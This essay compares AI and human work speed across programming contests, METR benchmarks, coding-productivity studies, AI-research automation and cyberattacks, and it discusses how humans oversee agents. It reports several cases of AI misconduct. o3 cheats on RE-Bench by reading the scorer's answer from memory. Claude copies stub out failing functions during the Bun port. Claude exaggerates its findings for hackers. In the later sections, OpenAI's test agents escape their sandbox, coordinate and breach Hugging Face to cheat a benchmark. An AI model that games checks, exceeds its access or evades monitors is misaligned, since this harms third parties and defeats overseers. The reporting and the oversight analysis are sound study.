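Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system had no internet access and combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that let it use more computing, but he did not say how much. The published accounts omit the chips used, the number of copies and the cost, so the match shows what OpenAI's system could do in seven hours but not how much computing it took.

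### A win with published costs

ALE-Agent, a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 in December 2025 against 804 people, who had four hours to write a program that planned production in an imaginary apple business. Some machines made apples, others made those machines, and the program had to decide which to upgrade and when.

ALE-Agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then went straight to first place. It briefly fell behind the eventual runner-up and led from about two and a half hours until the end. Sakana AI reports that the attempt cost about $1,300 and that the agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The calls averaged one every three seconds for four hours.

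ALE-Agent wrote many programs at once, tested them and used the results to guide the next round. Its winning program used simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to a plan and keeps those that improve it. Early on, the method also keeps some changes that make the plan worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre one. ALE-Agent's version could rebuild large parts of the plan at once, which the people who set the problem hadn't expected.

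Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, thought people were still better at the part that needed insight from small experiments. He attributed much of the win to an "overwhelming number of trial-and-error steps" combined with the models' reasoning.

The agent's full record is also weaker than its December win alone suggests. It placed 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* (2025). Even after the December win, its results across all contests ranked it 66th among active contestants.

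### Two, eight and 32 hours

AtCoder's contests compare people and AI at one time limit, whereas METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared them at several. Both groups worked on seven problems from AI research, such as speeding up a program that trains a language model. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. On each problem, the starting code scored 0 and a strong solution by METR scored 1.

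| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as people |
| 8 hours | People were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | People scored twice as high as the best agent |

The fourfold lead may come from a small difference in scores. People who spend two hours reading the code and planning may not have improved it yet, and the ratio can be large when one score is close to zero.

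The hours were totals that could be split across several attempts. An agent with eight hours could make one eight-hour attempt, four of two hours or sixteen of half an hour, and only its best result counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour attempts and o1-preview with two-hour ones. For people, the 32-hour result was the best of four eight-hour attempts by different experts, so it doesn't show what one person could do in 32 hours.

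This way of dividing the time helps explain why the curves crossed. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which gave them an early lead. But each new attempt started from scratch, whereas a person who discovers in the third hour why an idea fails can use that knowledge in the seventh. Repeated attempts do raise the chance of success. If each has a 10% chance of finding a good solution, at least one of four will succeed 34% of the time and at least one of sixteen 81% of the time. But more attempts won't help if the model never produces the right approach.

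The agents METR tested are now two years old, and their successors are much better at long tasks. It is harder to say where the curves would cross today, because a newer model's higher score can reflect better research, better cheating or both. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at RE-Bench problems. In one case, it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated.

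The AtCoder finals provide indirect evidence that people now take longer to overtake AI. In 2025, OpenAI's model led for most of a ten-hour contest and lost at the end, the same pattern as in RE-Bench but at a later hour. In 2026, its successor solved its last algorithm problem after nearly six hours, and it won the two-day contest too. Anthropic's newer models have also made large gains on a task of speeding up training code. On problems like these, which a computer can score, people probably now need well over eight hours to overtake AI, if they still do at all. Measuring how long they need would require running current agents and people on the same problems for several days.

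### What a time horizon measures

METR also summarises the difficulty of the tasks that a model can complete in one number, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on its software tasks. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

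where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The model then completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. (With a constant failure rate, as in Ord's model, the figures for one and 16 hours would be 84% and 6%.)

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours, though people often take it to mean that the model can work, or stay focused, for that long. The model might finish such a task in 20 minutes, or spend all day on a task that takes a person ten minutes and fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exchanged up to 2,000 messages while running a simulated vending machine, although its time horizon was less than an hour. A model could also have a long horizon because it solves hard problems quickly, without having to keep track of a long history.

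The horizon doesn't measure speed either. If a new chip made a model run twice as fast, its horizon would stay the same unless the model had been running out of time on some tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculation in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%.

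METR first estimated a time horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The corrected estimate is about 12 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which came next, is "at least 16 hours", but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Opus 4.6's 12 hours is therefore the latest of these values within the measurable range, and even that is very uncertain.

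The uncertainty grows because the best models now complete nearly all the tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks long enough for the model to fail. It has few, so one more success or failure can change the estimate a lot. Long tasks are also expensive to test on people, and METR has to estimate how long most of them would take a person.

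The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. In METR's original time-horizon study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer five hours might therefore take a maintainer an hour or less, so a model with a five-hour horizon based on newcomers' times could have a horizon of only an hour based on maintainers' times.

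The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They rarely require working with colleagues, adapting to changing requirements or deciding what is worth doing. A 12-hour horizon on these tasks is weak evidence that a model can replace a day and a half of an engineer's ordinary work, and weaker evidence about jobs outside software.

### How equal is equal time?

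AtCoder gave everyone the same hours on the clock, while METR's RE-Bench counted the total hours over all attempts. Sixteen half-hour attempts therefore counted as eight hours in RE-Bench, although sixteen copies of the agent could have made them in half an hour. The experts led at 32 total hours, but with enough machines an agent could have made 64 half-hour attempts at once and finished in half an hour, while four experts working at the same time would have needed eight hours.

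In Sakana AI's contest, the agent made 4,773 calls in four hours. If each call took five minutes, an illustrative figure, the agent did nearly 400 hours of work, with about 100 calls running at any moment. Any realistic figure gives the agent far more than the four hours of work that each person could do.

Such extra attempts can raise a score substantially. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a method that generates many programs, tests them and refines them. On the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, the method raised a small model's score from 291 to 468 points, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

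A larger system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 contest, compared with 498.27 for the best student. It had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students, but computing power isn't among the shared limits listed.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues) compared agents built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 40 past AtCoder problems. A simple agent that repeatedly revised its own program cost $11.10 per problem and performed at the level of the top 54.1% of people. ALE-Agent cost $100.33 per problem and reached the top 6.8%. The reported prices per call imply that ALE-Agent made roughly 890 calls per problem, compared with about 70 for the simple agent. Not all of the improvement came from the extra calls, because ALE-Agent also received expert advice on standard methods and used a better search method.

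The human winner has a similar advantage, because the winning result is the best of 804 contestants' attempts, and a different person might have won on another day. Comparing an AI system with the winner is therefore a much harder test than comparing it with a typical participant, and a team that shared its ideas would be harder still to match.

Whether people and AI should get equal time, money or attempts depends on the question being asked. A company that needs a delivery plan by tonight cares about time and price, and $1,300 may be cheap for a better plan. A researcher studying how well a model reasons needs to know how many attempts it made and what happened in a typical one.

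Running many copies of an AI also works well in contests like these because a computer can score the answers. For the 2025 final, AtCoder gave contestants a tool that generated test grids and showed how a program handled them, so an agent could compare thousands of candidate programs without human help.

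## Faster coding and the pace of whole projects

AtCoder's contests had fixed goals, and a computer could score every attempt. Most projects also require people to decide what to build, check the result and wait for slow processes, and a faster model may not speed up these steps much. The pace of whole projects matters most in AI research, because AI that speeds up the development of better AI could leave people less time to check each new system.

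### A mind that only runs faster

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "speed superintelligence", a system that can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. His example is a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

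One of the argument's two premises is that a mind running on a computer could think far faster than a brain. Bostrom supports this by comparing the firing rate of nerve cells with the clock speed of processors. Erdil's objection to using clock speeds applies here, so the comparison doesn't establish how large the speedup would be.

The other premise, which is part of Bostrom's definition, is that the machine can already do everything a person can. Current models have not been shown to meet this condition. A model that writes code 50 times as fast as a person but can't tell which program is worth writing would not get better at choosing by running faster.

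Bostrom also grants that the outside world would not speed up. At 10,000 times human speed, a teacup that takes half a second to hit the floor would seem to fall for well over an hour, so he expects such a mind to prefer digital work. Communicating over long distances would also feel slow. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours. The thesis written in an afternoon would therefore have to be on a subject like mathematics, since a study of how oak trees grow would still have to wait for the trees to grow.

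### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, called Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose coding takes up 60 days of a 100-day project. If it becomes ten times faster, it takes six days, the other work still takes 40, and the project is finished in 46 days, or 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 40 days would remain, so the project could never go more than 2.5 times as fast.

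The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the other 40 days stay fixed. If AI also halves that work, the project takes 26 days and is 3.8 times as fast. But if faster coding produces so much extra code that checking it stretches the 40 days to 60, the project takes 66 days and is only 1.5 times as fast. People can also shorten the other work by skipping some of it, though this may add more time later than it saves now. And when coding takes less effort, people start projects they would never have attempted otherwise, which aren't counted when comparing old and new completion times.

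### Two tasks with a ready-made test

The largest speedups come from tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which each new Claude model is given the code for training a small AI model and asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

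These are Anthropic's own measurements of how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude works. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. For example, code that already gets half of what its chips can deliver can at most double in speed. Comparing models on the same code is more informative, and the improvement between models is very large.

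The second task was a whole project, moving Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to switch because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they translated 535,496 lines of code. The new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days, and the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

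Writing the code took less of those 11 days than fixing it. Sumner's log shows about 758,000 added lines by four in the afternoon on the first day of commits, and he writes that none of the new code worked at first. Two days later, the copies were working through about 16,000 compiler errors, and the remaining time went mostly on failing tests. Some copies overwrote each other's work, and others got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed their instructions.

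Eleven days instead of a year is a 33-fold speedup in calendar time. But the Rust version was still only available as a preview when Sumner published his account on 8 July, 66 days after the start. In the meantime, the team had run 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known regressions. Measured to that date, the speedup is about 5.5-fold. Sumner reports, however, that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been running on the preview since 17 June, and the programmer Simon Willison found the unreleased version number in his own copy (Willison, 2026). The year of human work is an Anthropic employee's guess, and it is unclear how much of the later checking it includes, so the true ratio could be well above 5.5 or well below 33.

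The port was also about as favourable to AI as a large project can be. It began with a complete working example of the finished product, which few projects have, so the old code specified exactly what the new code had to do. The tests contained more than a million automatic checks that worked in either language.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the everyday work of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, as measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main program. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

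Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because some of that rise might have happened without AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By this estimate, AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who hadn't started yet, estimated average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these two methods understate a gain that grows as people keep using the tools.

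The gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in code started before 2022, though the 12% gain could have been due to chance. The median size of pull requests nearly doubled, which suggests that developers weren't splitting up their work to reach the target.

Review changed a great deal, although an estimate based on Amdahl's law would treat it as fixed. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented less, leaving written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

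This could be a real gain in efficiency, or it could save time now but create work for the company later. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, which is some evidence that the gain is real. But that measure doesn't capture undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain.

Human review has also declined elsewhere. *On Autopilot?*, a January 2026 study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made with AI help were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use in open-source AI research code. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors probably account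 for it.

### From code to releases

A merged pull request is only one piece of a program. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains into later stages of development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

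| What they counted | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing a day's work in minutes. The table suggests how that can be true even though users get only 30% more releases.

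Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to extra code being a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without a matching increase in human effort. Amdahl's law has the same mathematical form with an elasticity of 0.5. If the first part of the work has a weight of 60%, a tenfold gain in that part makes the whole 2.2 times as productive under Amdahl's law, but only about 1.4 times as productive at 0.25.

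The count of releases may understate the benefit, because one release can contain more improvements than another. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. These figures exclude software that companies write for their own use.

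### A trial that assigned AI at random

Neither of these two studies randomly assigned developers to use AI. Developers who choose to use it may differ from those who don't, or may start using it when they get busier, and even careful matching can miss this. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 that avoids this problem. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

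The slowdown result is out of date, since those developers used tools from early 2025. Their misjudgement of their own speed matters more today, because many of the impressive figures about AI research are based on people's own estimates of how much faster they work.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers returning from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. They probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

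### How much faster is AI research?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI research, all self-reported. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's research as one reason for doubt.

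In September 2026, Anthropic added an R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its overall progress.

These numbers can all be right. If 26% of the working time disappeared and nothing else changed, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require eliminating at least half of the time. The drop from eight times as much code to less than twice the progress resembles the drop Demirer and colleagues found between lines of code and releases. Anthropic itself cites Amdahl's law and reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

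Whether the bottleneck lasts depends on whether AI can take over the remaining work, above all choosing what to try next. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and had another copy of Claude judge whose next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5's step was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. In 127 other moments, selected because the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A model that improves on people's mistakes could be a useful adviser, but these results don't support letting it choose the direction alone.

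Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents used ten times as many hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. However, the agents designed all the experiments themselves, so the automation went beyond writing code.

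### Can the speedup feed itself?

Even a modest speedup could grow if each better model helped build the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to calculate whether this happens. They analyze a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models make research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself only if each round adds at least as much as the one before.

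They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. Each full point seems to make research about 9% more productive, so 0.065 points make it about 0.6% more productive. That eventually improves the algorithms by another 0.6%, which leads to a further 0.3% or so. The gains keep shrinking and, with the original 1%, add up to about 2.4%. For them not to shrink, each point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

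The inputs are too rough for the gap between 9% and 15% to be reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of algorithms triples every year, but they also list an estimate that it grows tenfold. With that estimate, all else equal, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the loop would already sustain itself. On the other hand, they assume that research effort also triples each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so total effort may be growing faster. If it grew ninefold a year, the threshold would be about 30%. The 9% comes from reported gains among engineers, which METR's trial gives good reason to distrust, and the researchers think it has been rising.

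Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the slow parts of research will stay slow. Testing ideas requires chips, and a model that proposes ideas ten times as fast doesn't give a company ten times as many chips. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues includes an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Nathan Lambert, who expects progress to look more linear than exponential, makes the related argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that the more agents and computing a company adds, the more of their work it loses to friction and repetition.

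Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a different result because they let automation spread and the extra income pay for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough or, in the terms of Amdahl's law, if the other 40 days keep shrinking fast enough. One reason to doubt that they will is that the developers on GitHub wrote 17 times as much code with AI but put out only 1.3 times as many releases.

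Waiting times also limit the pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. If each new model takes three months to train and test before researchers can use it, there can be at most four such rounds a year, however fast the model runs. Improvements to tools and harnesses can arrive sooner because they don't require a new model.

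Cunningham and colleagues also accept that the loop could speed up AI research and little else. Models might become very good at making training code faster, where a computer can check every attempt, but improve much less at work that is harder to judge.

AI companies could settle some of this by giving their teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

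## Speed in network attacks and in human oversight

Intruders in a computer network keep going while its defenders work out what is happening, so the speed and persistence of AI systems matter more directly for safety here than in office work or contests. The best evidence comes from a simulated attack, a spying campaign in 2025, and a breach in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents carried out without anyone at the company intending it.

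### A simulated attack without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An agent has to complete 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, this would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

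Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. It also completed AISI's other simulated attack, which the earlier version had failed. With only ten attempts per version, a difference at least as large as that between three and six would appear about 37% of the time even if both versions were equally likely to finish.

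AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens but published no running times, so the results don't show whether the model was faster than a person. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a total budget, which probably includes text the model reads as well as text it writes. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 7.2 million tokens in 20 hours. An attempt that used the whole budget would take longer than the 20 hours estimated for a person if the model wrote more than about 7% of the tokens, but it could finish far sooner if the model wrote much less than that.

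The test measures skill and persistence much more than speed. The network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so an agent could fail a hundred times at one step and use up only tokens. All the models got further with larger token budgets, but Mythos Preview also got further than Opus 4.6 on the same budget, which suggests greater skill. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

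### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations. It announced this two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company blamed a Chinese state-backed group, which had targeted about 30 organisations and automated 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic reported that only a few break-ins succeeded, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

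Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but soon corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. No person could type requests that fast, but hackers have long used programs that send many requests a second. Several copies of Claude also worked at once, so the rate doesn't show how fast any one of them was.

The share of work that was automated is also hard to interpret, because it depends on what counts as a piece of work. If people made five decisions and Claude took 5,000 actions, Claude did 99.9% of the work by count, but the five decisions may have included whom to attack and what to steal. Action counts in StarCraft were hard to interpret for the same reason.

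Some outside security researchers also told the news site Ars Technica that they doubted attackers could get so much more out of Claude than other users could. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let defenders check its account. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work. The hackers had to check such claims, which must have used up some of the time they had saved.

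### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach of July 2026 is much better documented. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI each published an account. Two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in exploiting software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except the 13 July cut-off, which METR reports.

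| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a shared message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | They obtain confidential data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | They run their first command on one of its servers |
| Early on 12 July | They have administrator-level access to several of its systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
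| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it |

The agents gained administrator-level access less than 13 hours after their first command. OpenAI's alert came almost eight days after that command and concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

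About 1,200 agents used the message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, or about nine a minute. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the tasks so that they could get a passing score by cheating.

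### Speed, copies, persistence and skill

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took over four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour, according to its timeline as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions on the busiest day, 11 July, which averages one every 11 seconds. A person could keep up that pace for a few minutes but not for a whole day. The attackers probably took more actions than were recovered, since some may have left no record.

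Much of this pace came from the number of agents. Divided equally among 700 agents, 17,600 actions would be about 25 each. Progress between stages was also slower than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. After an agent found working Hugging Face logins on 10 July, it took 19 hours to obtain confidential data and another 11.5 hours to run a command. Nobody has timed a team of skilled people on the same attack, so there is no human baseline for measuring how much faster the agents were.

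Having many copies also helped because they shared what they found. After one agent had obtained confidential data, hundreds of others dropped their own projects and joined the attack. *The Hugging Face cascade* puts the main shift at around midday on 11 July, about four hours before the first command. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but gave the others useful information, which a lone agent would have no reason to do.

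But METR couldn't tell how much the coordination helped. The agents duplicated work and got into conflicts, and by 13 July they still hadn't found a way to cheat that they trusted.

The evidence on persistence is more direct. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and many of these may be impossible. This 22% of the benchmark made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents rarely gave up on a task. They were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work, though a longer run also gave them more chances to find it.

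Hundreds of agents kept pursuing a passing score but did not sustain attention to the task it was meant to measure. The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw in one program, but these agents ended up attacking another company instead. An overseer who checked only whether the agents were still busy would not have noticed the problem.

Skill mattered as well, since the agents found security flaws that nobody had known about. A thousand less skilled agents might have found none in the same time. However, the agents' judgement was much worse than their technical skill. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had a cheat for every ExploitGym task within four hours. They didn't rely on it because they expected the scoring system to check how they had got their answers.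 Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round this check, but METR understands that OpenAI had never set one up, so the cheat would have worked.

Measuring how much each factor contributed would require repeating the test with fewer agents, shorter runs or a less capable model. That would be difficult now because OpenAI has locked away the model used by about 95% of the agents involved. This percentage doesn't prove that the model was more inclined to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI hasn't published how many agents of each kind it started.

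### How well people watch automation

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people supervise an automatic system. In their first experiment, 24 people used a computer flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction that the system missed.

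For some participants, the system caught a constant 87.5% or about 56% of malfunctions. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People caught 82% of the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed the same. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, 16 people only had to watch the gauges, and they were very good at catching the malfunctions the system missed under both conditions.

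So people could spot the failures, but they stopped checking often enough once they had other work and the system behaved predictably. Someone who approves a coding agent's actions while answering email is in a very similar position. A consistently good agent may be harder to supervise than an erratic one, because its supervisor has fewer reasons to check.

The participants were not pilots, and they knew that the system would make mistakes. Even at the higher reliability, the system missed one malfunction in eight. An AI agent might do something dangerous once in several months, and the vigilance decrement suggests that people would be even worse at catching something so rare. But a company can rotate its staff and give them no other duties, and the second experiment suggests that this would help a great deal.

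Even a perfectly attentive person couldn't have read everything the OpenAI agents wrote. Reading 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The agents' full records were far longer. METR had about 1,300 of these records, many containing millions of tokens. If the records averaged three million tokens, a person reading at a typical speed would need about 195,000 hours, or nearly a century of full-time work.

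### Alerts that didn't stop the agents

However, reading speed did not cause OpenAI's delay. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff rebuilt the service and allowed testing to resume two days later.

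The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Someone reading ten times as fast would probably have made the same decision, because OpenAI's incident response leaders hadn't yet recognised what the communication between agents meant. METR didn't investigate why OpenAI let the tests continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July.

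Response time mattered once the attack had begun. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. If they had received an alert at the first command on 11 July and responded at the same pace, they would have begun at about 21:40. By then, the agents had taken keys to Hugging Face's private network, its source code and its messaging system.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something. If the staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 11 July, that would have meant a pause by about 17:10, before the agents took those keys, though they had already obtained some confidential data that morning.

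### Automated defenders and monitors

If people are too slow to watch AI agents, other AI systems can do much of the watching, and a breach at Hugging Face offers some evidence that this works. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system sorting its security signals first flagged the breach. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work the company estimates would usually take days. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as calling it impractical to reconstruct the events by hand. At one minute per event, reviewing 17,000 events would take a person about seven working weeks.

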